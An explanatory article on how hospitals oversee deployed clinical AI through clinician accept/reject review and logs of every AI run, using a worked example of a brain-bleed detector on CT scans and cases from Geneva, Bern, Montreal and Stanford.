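# How clinician review and continuous monitoring oversee clinical AI in use

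## What oversight of clinical AI consists of after deployment

Clinical AI is machine-learning software whose output informs patient care. Some of it reads scans, some predicts which patients on a ward will deteriorate, and some drafts notes and letters. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and only three had undergone a study of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Much of the evidence about these products will therefore come from their use on patients in hospitals.

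Hospitals have two main tools for that learning. Clinicians accept, edit or reject the AI's outputs, one patient at a time. The hospital can also log every run, meaning each time the AI is used on one patient's data.

### One scan, from the scanner to the log

An AI that flags bleeding inside the skull on CT scans of the head depends on routing software to pick the right images out of each study and pass them to it. The software relies on DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and HL7, a standard for messages between hospital systems. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, warns that the labels in DICOM files are often too variable or incomplete to route scans reliably. Routing failures are easy to overlook because a scan that never reached the AI carries no flag,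 just like a scan that the AI judged clear.

If the images do arrive, the AI returns a yes or a no, often with a coloured overlay on the suspicious area, and a flagged scan may move up the radiologist's reading list. The result usually goes to the PACS, the archive where radiologists store and view images. The radiologist opens the scan, reaches her own conclusion and signs a report, and the emergency physician treats the patient based on that report. Some hospitals have two people read the scan. At Geneva University Hospitals, a resident (a doctor training in radiology) writes a preliminary report around the clock, and a senior radiologist verifies it later.

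A single scan involves several decisions, made by the routing software, the AI, one or two radiologists and the treating physician. Each decision can leave a record, but not every hospital keeps one. The radiologist's judgment of the AI's result is the most likely to be missing. Brady and colleagues found that most PACS software gave radiologists no way to change that result. In a hospital with such software, a radiologist's disagreement appears only as a mismatch between the AI's flag in one system and a sentence of her report in another, and someone has to compare the two to find it.

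### The running example: 10,000 scans

Suppose a hospital runs this AI on 10,000 head scans, and 500 of the patients have a bleed. The AI flags 425 of those 500. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 scans without a bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 425 | 475 | 900 |
| AI does not flag the scan | 75 | 9,025 | 9,100 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the AI flags (425 of 500, or 85%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the AI does not flag (9,025 of 9,500, or 95%). Positive predictive value is the share of the AI's flags that are correct (425 of 900, or 47%).

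More than half the flags are wrong, then, although the AI handles 95% of the bleed-free scans correctly. The reason is that scans without a bleed outnumber scans with one by nineteen to one, and 5% of a very large group comes to more than 85% of a small one. Writing *p* for the prevalence, the share of scanned patients who have a bleed, gives the general formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

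When *p* is 5%, the formula gives the 47% in the example. Overall accuracy is of little use here, because the AI is right on 9,450 of 10,000 scans, or 94.5%, while a program that never flagged anything would be right on 95%.

These invented numbers are close to real ones. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, tested a commercial product on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva and found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 94.4%. The positive predictive value was 73.2%, much higher than the imaginary AI's, mostly because 15.4% of the patients had a bleed. At that prevalence, the imaginary AI's value would be 76%. For emergency departments that scan a broader mix of patients, the 2025 meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding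 detection* puts the value at roughly 50% to 61%.

All of these figures depend on a reference standard, the best available way to establish the truth about a case. In Geneva it was the senior radiologist's final report. That is reasonable for a bleed, which a specialist can usually see on the image. Staff can't check a prediction of deterioration this way, so they have to wait to find out whether the patient gets worse.

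### Why earlier tests do not settle later accuracy

A hospital that has read the published studies might expect sensitivity above 85%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.5%. That figure combines many algorithms, so it doesn't predict how any one of them will perform. Results also vary widely for a single product. Pedrini and colleagues compared their result with five other studies of the same software, and sensitivity ranged from 68.2% to 92.3%.

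Differences between patients probably explain some of that spread. In Geneva the software caught 97.7% of cases that combined several types of bleeding, but only 58.5% of subdural bleeds, which collect between the brain and its outer covering. It also tended to miss small or older bleeds of any kind. Two hospitals using the same software on different mixes of bleeds would therefore get different sensitivities, even if both measured accurately.

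Testing the AI on local scans before it goes live addresses this problem for the patients and machines at the time. Later, the data can start to differ from the data the developers used to build the AI, which is called dataset shift. A change in the AI's accuracy over time is called performance drift. Dataset shift can happen without performance drift, because many changes in the data are harmless.

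Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the view of an expert group that the British medicines and devices regulator hosted. They use "drift" to cover three kinds of change: in the distribution of the inputs, P(*X*); in the frequency of the condition that the AI is meant to detect, P(*y*); and in the relation between the two, P(*y*|*X*).

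Changes to equipment outside the AI system can alter the AI's inputs. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in its guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, describes a breast-screening site that installed a routine software upgrade on its mammography system. The AI had not changed, but its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, tripled to nearly 50% because the upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images. The site had to set a new decision threshold.

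A new referral habit alone can change how common the condition is among scanned patients. Suppose the hospital in the running example begins to scan many more patients with minor head injuries, so that only 200 in every 10,000 have a bleed. The AI's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but it now flags 170 patients with a bleed and 490 without. Its positive predictive value drops from 47% to 26%, which radiologists would experience as the AI getting worse.

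The relation between a model's inputs and a medical condition changes when the definition of the condition changes. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of a revised blood-sugar threshold for diagnosis, which can mean that a patient with the same test result counts as ill under one guideline and healthy under the next.

Manufacturers also change the AI. After an update to a tool that measures lung nodules, a hospital ran the old and new versions on the same scans, and the Royal College reports that they gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. The measured size differed enough to change the follow-up in about 20% of patients. Such an update may well improve the tool, but the hospital's earlier test covered only the old version.

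Staff habits also matter, and accuracy figures may not show problems with them at all. The Royal College describes a hypothetical case in which a radiographer notices a bleed on a child's scan but tells no one, assuming the AI will move the scan to the top of the list. The AI is approved only for adults, and the report comes several hours late, even though the AI's sensitivity in adults has not changed.

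### Evaluation, audit, monitoring and surveillance

The Royal College distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one. Evaluation happens before or at deployment and confirms that the AI performs as expected. An audit is a structured, periodic review of outputs against a reference standard. Monitoring is continuous or routine observation of indicators that might reveal a change.

The framework in *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) begins by evaluating the AI on stored scans. Evaluation can also use live scans in silent mode, with the AI's output hidden from clinicians. The Geneva study used silent mode and sent the AI's results to a separate archive that the radiologists could not open, so their reports were independent of the AI.

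In practice, an audit team establishes whether the AI was right, for instance by having an expert reread the scans on which the AI and the report disagree, and can then calculate sensitivity and specificity. This takes time, so audits happen every few months or once a year; Brady and colleagues set a yearly re-evaluation as the minimum. Monitoring instead uses data that are available immediately, such as the share of scans that the AI flags, the processing time, or the disagreement rate, which is the share of reviewed runs in which the clinician's conclusion differs from the AI's.

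In the running example, the AI normally flags 9% of scans. Suppose the rate rises to 13%, or 1,300 flags per 10,000 scans. This could happen because twice as many patients have bleeds (850 correct flags and 450 false ones) or because a scanner upgrade raised the number of false flags from 475 to 875. Monitoring picks up the rise within days or weeks, but someone has to look at the scans to learn which of the two caused it. In the Royal College's illustration, a disagreement rate that rises from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles triggers a targeted review of the cases and closer monitoring until the department understands the cause.

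Continuous monitoring can also narrow down where a fault lies. Brady and colleagues imagine a hospital where the AI for detecting brain bleeds seems to be getting worse, and the problem can be traced through the hospital's records to one CT scanner after a software upgrade. However, in 2024 they thought most institutions would be unable to build such a monitoring system. They also cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their AI's diagnostic accuracy.

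The hospital does all of this work, which is called post-deployment monitoring. Post-market surveillance is the checking that the law requires the manufacturer to do. A manufacturer can gather complaints and failures from every site that uses its product, but it often lacks the final reports and outcomes that would show whether a given flag was correct. The hospital has those, but only for its own patients. The terms are used loosely, so readers may need to check who is responsible for the surveillance a document describes. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?*, for example, uses "postdeployment surveillance" for a phase of the hospital's own work.

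US organizations are still developing shared methods for overseeing clinical AI after deployment. Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit ECRI, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use and was looking for hospitals to take part, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The American College of Radiology will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries's *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (2026).

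### How much of the work a human checks

Hospitals differ in how they involve staff in overseeing AI. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call the most familiar arrangement human-in-the-loop, in which a member of staff reviews each output and decides whether to use it. Under human-on-the-loop, the AI acts first, and staff review selected cases afterwards or take over those that meet set criteria for doubt. In an automated arrangement, the AI does the task at scale and passes only exceptions to people. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, divide the range into five arrangements, the last of which involves no human. They favour human-on-the-loop for high-stakes imaging, with staff supervising the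 system largely by using statistics to track whether its inputs and outputs stay stable and how far its predictions have moved from those at the start of deployment.

Each step along the range saves time but adds risk. In the running example, a radiologist who reads all 10,000 scans can still catch a bleed that the AI fails to flag. If the hospital let the AI clear the unflagged scans alone, it would save 9,100 readings but clear 75 patients who have a bleed. Few hospitals would accept that risk for brain bleeds. The balance may be different for a low-risk task, and Poursoltan and colleagues point to a Utah programme that lets AI refill prescriptions. They expect that keeping a human in the loop will always be the right arrangement for many uses, and they do not treat automation as the natural end point.

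Requiring human review of an AI's output guarantees less than it seems to. Schabacker gives the example of a rule that a clinician must look at every X-ray an AI has interpreted. A brief glance satisfies the rule, and the organisation still does not know how often its reviewers catch serious errors. Reviewers may miss such errors in practice because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

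A hospital never sees the two-by-two table above. It sees only 900 flagged scans, 9,100 unflagged scans, and the signed reports. Some of the radiologists who signed them examined the scan closely, and others had already seen the AI's result. How much of the table can the hospital recover from clinicians' decisions, given that the 75 missed bleeds are among the unflagged scans, where clinicians had no AI result to reject? And what more can it learn from the log about AI runs that no clinician judged, or about a change that each clinician saw only one patient at a time?

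## What a log of every AI run records

A useful log has one record for every run, including the runs that fail. Electronic health record systems often keep audit logs of who opened which patient's file, but those logs do not show when an AI ran or what it produced. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) proposed MedLog, a standard format for recording this information, and tried it at hospitals in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States.

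### The fields of a record

For the AI that flags brain bleeds, one record might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input identifiers and acquisition data | Scan number, scanner, scanner software, slice thickness | Which images did the AI receive, and from which machine? |
| Model version | 3.2.1 | Has the AI itself changed? |
| Output and score | Flag, 0.62 | What did the AI conclude, and how close was the call? |
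| Threshold | 0.50 | Would the same score have led to a flag last month? |
| Times | Scan finished 02:10, result back 02:14 | Did the result arrive early enough to matter? |
| Status, with any skip or failure reason | Completed | Did the AI run, and if not, why not? |
| Opening of the result | 02:31, on-call radiologist | Could the result have influenced the report? |
| Clinician's response | Rejected | Did the radiologist agree? |
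| Later outcome | No bleed in the senior radiologist's final report | Was the AI right? |

MedLog receives these entries at different times. The first message, sent when the run starts, contains the input, the patient and the model version. Later messages add the output, the clinician's feedback and the outcome under the same identifier. If the AI crashes halfway, the log still has the first message but no output.

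The log needs separate fields for the score and the threshold. If it holds only "flag" or "no flag", it cannot show which of them caused a change in the share of scans flagged. Suppose that share falls from 9% to 7% one week. The cause could be a setting, if someone raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 that week. If the threshold did not change and the scores fell, the cause is in the images or the model.

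For an AI that predicts deterioration, the record also needs to include the age of each input. BEACON, an AI in the intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern, recalculates the risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. It relies partly on lactate, a blood test that doctors use to spot failing circulation. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, Noori and colleagues found that BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A low score could mean only that nobody had taken blood recently, and clinicians at the bedside had no way to see this. BEACON's developers had suspected this effect and found only a minor one in tests on stored data, but those tests left out the moments when measurements were missing.

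### Why every run needs a record

Suppose radiologists reject 45 of the AI's flags in April and 60 in May. If the AI raised 90 flags in April and 120 in May, the rejection rate stayed at 50%. If it raised 90 in both months, the rate rose from 50% to 67%. A department that records only rejections or complaints can't tell which happened, because it doesn't know how many flags the AI raised.

A log of every run lets a unit check a complaint against all its alarms. Clinicians at the Bern unit said that BEACON raised too many alarms just after admission. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and patients who later deteriorated had these early alarms about as often as patients who stayed stable. The early alarms therefore gave doctors little information, and the unit stopped sending them.

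Logging every run also helps measure how well the AI works for small groups of patients. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment. Only 2,122 were for evening appointments. The AI predicted that 31.7% of these patients would miss their appointment, but 58.5% did. A 1% random sample of the log would have held about 21 evening appointments, too few to measure this gap precisely.

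A false-alarm rate can mislead if it is calculated per run rather than per patient. BEACON produced 223,840 records for 212 patients, an average of more than 1,000 each, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per run would mean about ten false alarms per patient. A log that records only alerts can't show whether the AI was running between them. In the Vietnamese pilot, an AI monitored tetanus patients through a wearable sensor, and MedLog stored a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. An hour without records could mean either that the scores were low or that the program was down.

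The AI's own log may also leave out patients whose data never reached the AI. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes an AI that looks for fatty liver on abdominal CT scans. Its developers searched the hospital's reporting database separately and found 3,178 scans over 60 days that looked eligible. Of these, 2,697 reached the AI server, and the developers could count the 481 that didn't only because of the separate search. The software then rejected 1,706 scans because their slices were too thick, too thin or uneven. The AI analysed the remaining 991, which were 37% of the scans the server received but only 31% of those that looked eligible.

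### PACS-AI at the Montreal Heart Institute

PACS-AI is an open-source platform that hospitals install on their own computers to run imaging AI. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at six hospitals and gives usage figures from the Montreal Heart Institute.

The platform checks the hospital's image archive for new studies, usually every 60 seconds. It reads each study's DICOM labels, copies the eligible studies to a local server once the scanner has finished, and sends them to the models selected by the hospital's rules. The results go back to the archive. A worklist shows each model's progress on each study, and its history records the model version, the start time, the duration, the outcome, and whether a person or the schedule started the run. If a model did not run, the entry gives a reason.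 It is listed as a skip if the model was never meant to run, for instance because it isn't registered for that hospital, and as a failure if the model should have run but could not, perhaps because image data were missing or the computer ran out of memory.

In Montreal, three models read coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. CathEF estimates how much blood the left side of the heart pumps out with each beat, DeepRV grades the function of the right side, and DeepCORO-CLIP looks for narrowed arteries. Between June 6 and July 22, 2026, the platform handled 413 studies and created 607 jobs, each applying one model to one study. Of these jobs, 515 finished and 92 (15.2%) failed.

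In all 92 failures, the platform rejected the job before the model started because the study it had copied contained no diagnostic coronary angiogram. If the log had not recorded this reason, staff might have looked for a fault in the models. Instead, they can check the step that selects and copies studies. They still have to check the archive to find out whether nobody filmed the coronary arteries in those procedures, in which case the platform was right to reject the jobs, or whether the videos existed but were not copied.

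Accuracy scores would have missed these failures because they compare the AI's answers with the truth, and the failed runs produced no answers. In an earlier prospective study of 207 patients, CathEF had an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting a weakened left ventricle. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. CathEF's AUROC would stay at 0.84 even if half of next month's jobs failed at random.

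Failed runs can have a large effect on patients. Suppose 15% of the 10,000 head scans in the running example never get through the AI, and bleeds are as common among them as among the rest. The AI processes 425 of the 500 bleeds and flags 85% of those, or 361. Its measured sensitivity is still 85%, but the hospital gets a flag for only 72% of its patients with bleeds. If the failures all come from the emergency department's scanner, where bleeds are more common, that share is below 72%.

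*STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for testing AI on pathology slides, lists failures at other points in the process: eligible cases that the system never identifies, slides that it can't retrieve, jobs that crash, and results that arrive too late to use. An accuracy audit can easily miss a late result, because it would count a correct flag as a success even if the radiologist had signed the report an hour earlier. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care puts this kind of checking in its own category, called system integrity, which covers uptime, software errors and side effects of changes in the surrounding IT. Stanford has separate categories for performance and for benefit to patients and clinicians.

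### Keeping track of versions

A version number is useful only if it covers everything that can change the output. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, point out that this includes the model, the code that prepares the data, the threshold, the connections to other systems and the software libraries. They want each clinical release to have a locked version and a record of the data and libraries behind it. They also say that the model's claimed performance needs to be reassessed if anyone retrains it or changes a threshold or an input mapping.

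The Montreal team found that the same model gave inconsistent results under different versions of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, because some versions processed the images differently. PACS-AI therefore ships each model in a container, a package that includes the libraries it needs, and pins the version so that every run in the log points to one fixed package. Each container also comes with ten benchmark exams. Before going live, a hospital runs the model on these exams and checks that the predictions match those from the original site.

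Ten exams are enough to catch a fault that affects most images. They would almost certainly reveal the lung-nodule update that the Royal College of Radiologists described, which changed the nodule count in 80% of cases. But about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), ten randomly chosen exams would miss a fault that affects one image in twenty. The exams also test only whether the model behaves as it did elsewhere, not whether it is accurate on the new hospital's patients.

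Campanella and colleagues also use the version number to avoid running a model on the same slide twice, which could easily happen because their software searches for new slides in overlapping time windows. The software gives each job a key computed from the slide's identifier and location and the model's name and version, and skips the slide if that key already exists. A new version produces a new key, so the software runs the slide again. If a supplier changed the model but not the version number, the old and new models would share keys, and the log would record them as one model.

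Published evidence often can't be tied to a specific version of the software. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of commercial AI for eye images and found that only 35 (27%) reported which version they had tested. A hospital that logs its own version may therefore be unable to check whether it matches the one tested.

### Silent runs as a baseline

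To notice a change, a hospital needs to know what is normal, which it can learn by running the AI in silent mode. In the running example, a month in silent mode would show the usual share of flagged scans (9%), spread of scores, failure rate and delay, all before the AI could influence anyone.

Tests on stored data are a poor substitute for a log of live predictions. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran twelve models silently at Stanford for five weeks. Each predicted, when a doctor ordered a blood test, whether the result would be abnormal. All twelve had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 lower on live patients than on stored records. The sodium model's fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Some of the loss may reflect changes in patients or practice since the stored data were collected, items that were in the research database but not yet available at the moment of prediction, or imperfect matching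 between the two data sources. A hospital that used 0.79 as its baseline would have seen a drop on the first day and might have mistaken it for drift.

A silent run can also serve as a comparison group after launch. Penda Health, a primary-care provider in Kenya, gave some of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which uses a language model to warn of possible errors. As *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains, the tool also ran hidden for the other clinicians and logged the alerts they would have seen. Penda could compare what the two groups did in visits that triggered the same kind of alert.

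The baseline has limits. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's alarms, compared with 60% at comparable times without an alarm. The patients' worsening condition might explain both the alarms and the tests. But if alarms prompt tests, BEACON receives fresher data when doctors can see its alarms than when it runs silently, and its scores will differ for that reason alone. "Silently tested" can also refer to many kinds of test. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the reviewers found huge variation in methods and measures and no clear guidelines.

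### Where logs break

An AI run can finish without any clinician seeing the result. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* found that clinicians tended to bypass or ignore an AI tool when it lagged or was awkward to use. If the log doesn't record whether anyone opened a result, an ignored result looks the same as one that a radiologist read and agreed with. Suppose the AI raises 120 flags, and radiologists open 80 and reject 60. They rejected half of all flags, but three quarters of the ones they saw. In Montreal, clinicians consulted a result in about 110 procedures a month at the latest count, which is fewer than the number of runs. A record that a result was opened proves that it was on a screen, but not that anyone read it.

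A log that takes its timestamps from the AI's server also won't show delays between the server and the clinician's screen. Penda learned by watching clinicians at work that slow computer systems were holding up AI Consult's feedback, a problem that testing before launch had not revealed.

Suppliers control much of the rest. *A responsible framework for applying artificial intelligence on medical images and signals* (Thériault-Lauzier, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) warns that closed commercial software may restrict access to data or make it hard to extract. Noori and colleagues suggest placing the logging software at the gateway through which hospital systems call the AI, which requires no change to the model. But a gateway can record only what passes through it. If the product returns only a yes or a no, the hospital can't see the underlying scores moving towards the threshold before the answers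 change.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that suppliers may also patch or retrain a model, or change the software it depends on, long after the hospital has bought it. A French guide from the national health authority and the data protection authority, CNIL (2026), advises hospitals to use the contract to secure access to the technical logs, even when the supplier hosts the AI, and to require advance notice of every update with notes on what changed. It also recommends a performance check after any major update to the model. A hospital without such a contract could still run the same set of scans through the model every week and check whether the answers change.

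The outcome field is the hardest to fill because the outcome is often recorded much later, in another system. Corbin and colleagues wrote a small program for each model to fetch it. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the program takes the patient's identifier and discharge time from the log, waits, and checks the health record for a new admission. If the patient was readmitted to a hospital whose records the program can't search, the log will wrongly show no readmission. Noori and colleagues add that when a doctor's action follows a recommendation, the timing is weak evidence that the recommendation caused it, since the doctor may have seen the recommendation but acted for unrelated reasons. They suggest recording how strong each link between recommendation and action is.

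Some AI use never reaches the log, such as a doctor's questions to a consumer chatbot on a personal phone. Noori and colleagues warn that once a hospital starts to judge an AI by its log, people may improve the numbers by narrowing what they record.

### Privacy and retention

A log detailed enough to investigate a missed bleed contains patients' identities and medical details, and shows how individual clinicians behave. PACS-AI went through a formal privacy assessment under Québec's law on health information, which Kadoury and colleagues call more prescriptive than either the European or the US rules. The assessment found no structural barrier to compliance because the platform runs inside the hospital, exports no data, analyses images that patients have already agreed to have taken, and lets each site set its own access and retention rules. A product that sends scans to a supplier's cloud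 could not rely on that finding. The legal scholar who led the assessment also co-wrote the article, so it was not an outside review.

The assessment led to seven practices, which the team now applies at every installation. For the log, hospitals must record who accessed what, when and why, and set explicit schedules for keeping and destroying data. They must also mention AI in the imaging consent form, host the platform and manage logins on their own systems, and check the configuration against local law before going live. They document why they chose each model and use its alerts to set priorities, never as final judgments. The last practice is a separate privacy assessment for each site, where feasible.

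In France, how long to keep an AI record depends on whether it is part of the patient's file. According to CNIL, AI results that enter the file follow the file's retention rules, which can mean 20 years after the last visit. For AI data outside the file, French law sets no general period, only the principle that personal data should be kept no longer than its purpose requires. EU rules set a six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk AI, but six months may be too short for monitoring. If a yearly audit in December suggests that a scanner upgrade in March caused false flags, the hospital needs the records from February to compare results before and after the upgrade.

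Storage costs, like privacy, are a reason to keep less. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full detail during pilots and after major updates, then detail for only a sample of runs, with summaries kept for longer. They caution that keeping only high-risk cases would favour those that already looked unusual. In the running example, a hospital that kept detailed records only for the 900 flagged scans would lose the detailed records of all 75 missed bleeds. A short record of every run, with full detail for a random sample of both flagged and unflagged scans, would preserve the total number of scans and some chance of studying the misses. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends that the log also include its own logging and retention policy, which would help a later investigator distinguish a scan the AI never read from one whose record the hospital deleted.

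## How accept and reject decisions are captured and what they mean

The clinician's response is one field in the log, and hospitals can fill it in several ways. Some ask the radiologist to click accept or reject, some ask her to redraw what the AI drew, and others infer her response from the report she signs anyway.

### Ways of recording a response

An agree-or-disagree button takes one click per result. If each response takes five seconds, responding to all 10,000 scans in the running example would take radiologists about 14 hours. Responding only to the 900 flagged scans would take 75 minutes, but the hospital would then get no responses on the unflagged scans, which include the bleeds the AI missed.

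At a 2024 webinar hosted by the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, Walter Wiggins, a neuroradiologist at Greensboro Radiology, discussed how his group chose what feedback to collect. The group uses small feedback windows provided by the AI's suppliers, and it had to decide whether to ask about correct flags, false flags, misses or all of them. It chose to include correct flags, especially when the radiologist might not have found the abnormality alone. A system that collects only complaints would not record those cases.

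Clinicians can add detail to a rejection by choosing reasons from a list. In PACS-AI, the imaging platform used in Montreal, a fixed questionnaire opens only after a negative rating, so a satisfied clinician needs just one click. Kadoury and colleagues argue that free-text impressions can't be used to recalibrate a model or track its fairness, whereas fixed answers tied to a model version can be counted. However, a fixed list captures only the problems its designers expected. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* also wanted to mark where on the image the error was and optionally add a short comment. They complained of AI that kept mistaking nipple shadows or heart monitor leads for disease on chest X-rays. With marked locations, a developer could see that leads were causing the false flags, which would not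 be clear from a count alone.

When the AI draws an outline or takes a measurement, the clinician can correct it, and the correction shows the size and direction of the error. If an AI outlines a bleed as 30 millilitres and the radiologist extends the outline to 36, the AI's volume was 17% too low. Ten corrections in the same direction would suggest that the AI regularly underestimates bleeds, which ten clicks on "disagree" would not reveal. Kadoury and colleagues call such edits more informative than button clicks, and developers can use them to retrain the model. Edits also take much longer than clicks. At two minutes each, correcting the outlines of 425 bleeds would take about 14 hours. An outline that nobody edits is hard to interpret, since it may be accurate, good enough for the purpose, or unexamined.

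Comparing the AI's output with the signed report takes no extra time from the radiologist who reads the scan. The Royal College of Radiologists describes how an audit team can do this for collapsed lungs. Software searches the reports for the word "pneumothorax", excludes phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and matches each report to the AI's result, so an expert rereads only the mismatches. The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that manual comparison was fairly common, although ten participants were not yet monitoring AI at all, often because their projects were at an early stage.

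Language models can now read radiology reports in large numbers. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes earlier work by Rohren and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to read the reports of 332,809 head CT scans from 37 radiology practices and compared them with the results of a commercial AI that detects brain bleeds. The AI had flagged 13,569 of the scans, or 4%. At five seconds per scan, radiologists would have needed more than 460 hours to click a button for all 332,809.

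Automatic comparison also makes errors. Suppose the reports in the running example are always right, but the software misreads 2% of them. The AI and the reports truly differ on 550 scans (475 false flags and 75 missed bleeds). The software would find 539 of these and add 189 false mismatches, so about a quarter of the scans it sent to an expert would be false mismatches. Ambiguous wording, such as "a trace of blood cannot be excluded", makes misreading more likely, and according to the 2025 study, earlier research has not dealt with it consistently.

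A match between the AI and the report can also be misleading. If the AI flags a harmless calcification as a bleed and the radiologist finds a real bleed elsewhere in the same scan, the software counts the two results as agreeing. The radiologist may also have followed the AI. In the 2025 study, radiologists could see the AI's results when they wrote their reports, which the study acknowledges as a source of bias. A presentation published by the FDA on monitoring generative AI describes comparison with reports as scalable and continuous but subject to a built-in error rate. It describes expert review as more accurate and able to detect automation bias in clinicians, but intermittent and expensive.

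### The 70% button finding

Clinicians do not always press the button that matches their own conclusion. At a webinar in March 2026, Geraldine Dean, a radiologist who leads AI work at an English hospital trust and at the diagnostics company Unilabs, described a test of this. Her team used a set of cases in which the radiologists and the AI were known to agree every time, but the button responses showed 70% agreement.

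The published account of this result is Balci's *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, an article on the website of deepc, which sells AI monitoring software. The article doesn't give the number of cases or radiologists, or explain the mismatched responses. Radiologists might have pressed the wrong button, or pressed "disagree" because they disliked the AI's outline or found its result unhelpful. The Royal College's guidance, which Dean helped to write, recommends tracking disagreement but doesn't include the figure. The result is therefore a good reason for hospitals to test their own buttons, but they can't use 70% as a correction factor.

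The consequences of such an error rate can still be worked out. Let *a* be the true rate of agreement, *s* the share of agreements that clinicians record as agreements, and *d* the share of disagreements that they record as disagreements. Then:

recorded agreement = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

In Dean's test, *a* was 1, so *s* equals the recorded agreement rate of 70%. The test can't measure *d*, because it contained no disagreements. Suppose, generously, that clinicians always record a disagreement correctly (*d* = 1) and that they truly agree with the AI on 95 of every 100 results. They would record about 66 agreements and 34 disagreements, only five of which would be real. If true agreement then fell to 90%, real disagreements would double, but the recorded agreement rate would drop only from 66.5% to 63%.

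Balci reports that Dean's team also used a language model to compare AI results with radiologists' reports for about a thousand CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The resulting figures were closer than the button data to a reference standard set by four independent radiologists, though Balci doesn't say by how much. For another AI, which produced over a hundred findings per case, the language model went through 100,000 cases in three days, while human reviewers were still working on day 64. With that kind of AI, radiologists also couldn't realistically use a button to confirm a hundred findings on every scan.

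### What one rejection can mean

Suppose radiologists reject five of the AI's flags in one night:

- A flag marks a calcified spot that looks like blood. The AI is wrong.
- A flag marks a small, old bleed that the treating doctors already know about and that changes nothing in the patient's care.
- A flag repeats a correct one from a scan of the same patient two hours earlier.
- A correct flag arrives after the radiologist has already described the bleed in her report.
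- A flag marks a thin subdural bleed that the radiologist has missed.

If the log holds only "rejected", these five entries look identical. A hospital that counted them all as AI errors would conclude that all five flags were wrong, when four were correct. Each entry also calls for a different response. The supplier might need to retrain the model for the calcification, but a repeated flag requires a change to the software's settings and a late flag requires a faster connection. Someone needs to call the patient's doctor urgently about the missed bleed.

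Radiologists who use such tools report several of these problems. Del Gaizo and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed radiologists who read head scans remotely with a commercial AI tool. In free-text answers, the radiologists complained of false flags caused by calcification and image artefacts, and of results that came late or only some of the time.

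People can also disagree with part of an answer. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), readers commented on GPT-4o's feedback about how residents' breast-imaging reports differed from those of senior radiologists. The readers said some of the differences were only stylistic, and one thought that a distinction between two categories of suspicion was not clinically relevant. Another accepted GPT-4o's conclusion but thought its reasoning was wrong, a response that neither "agree" nor "disagree" describes well.

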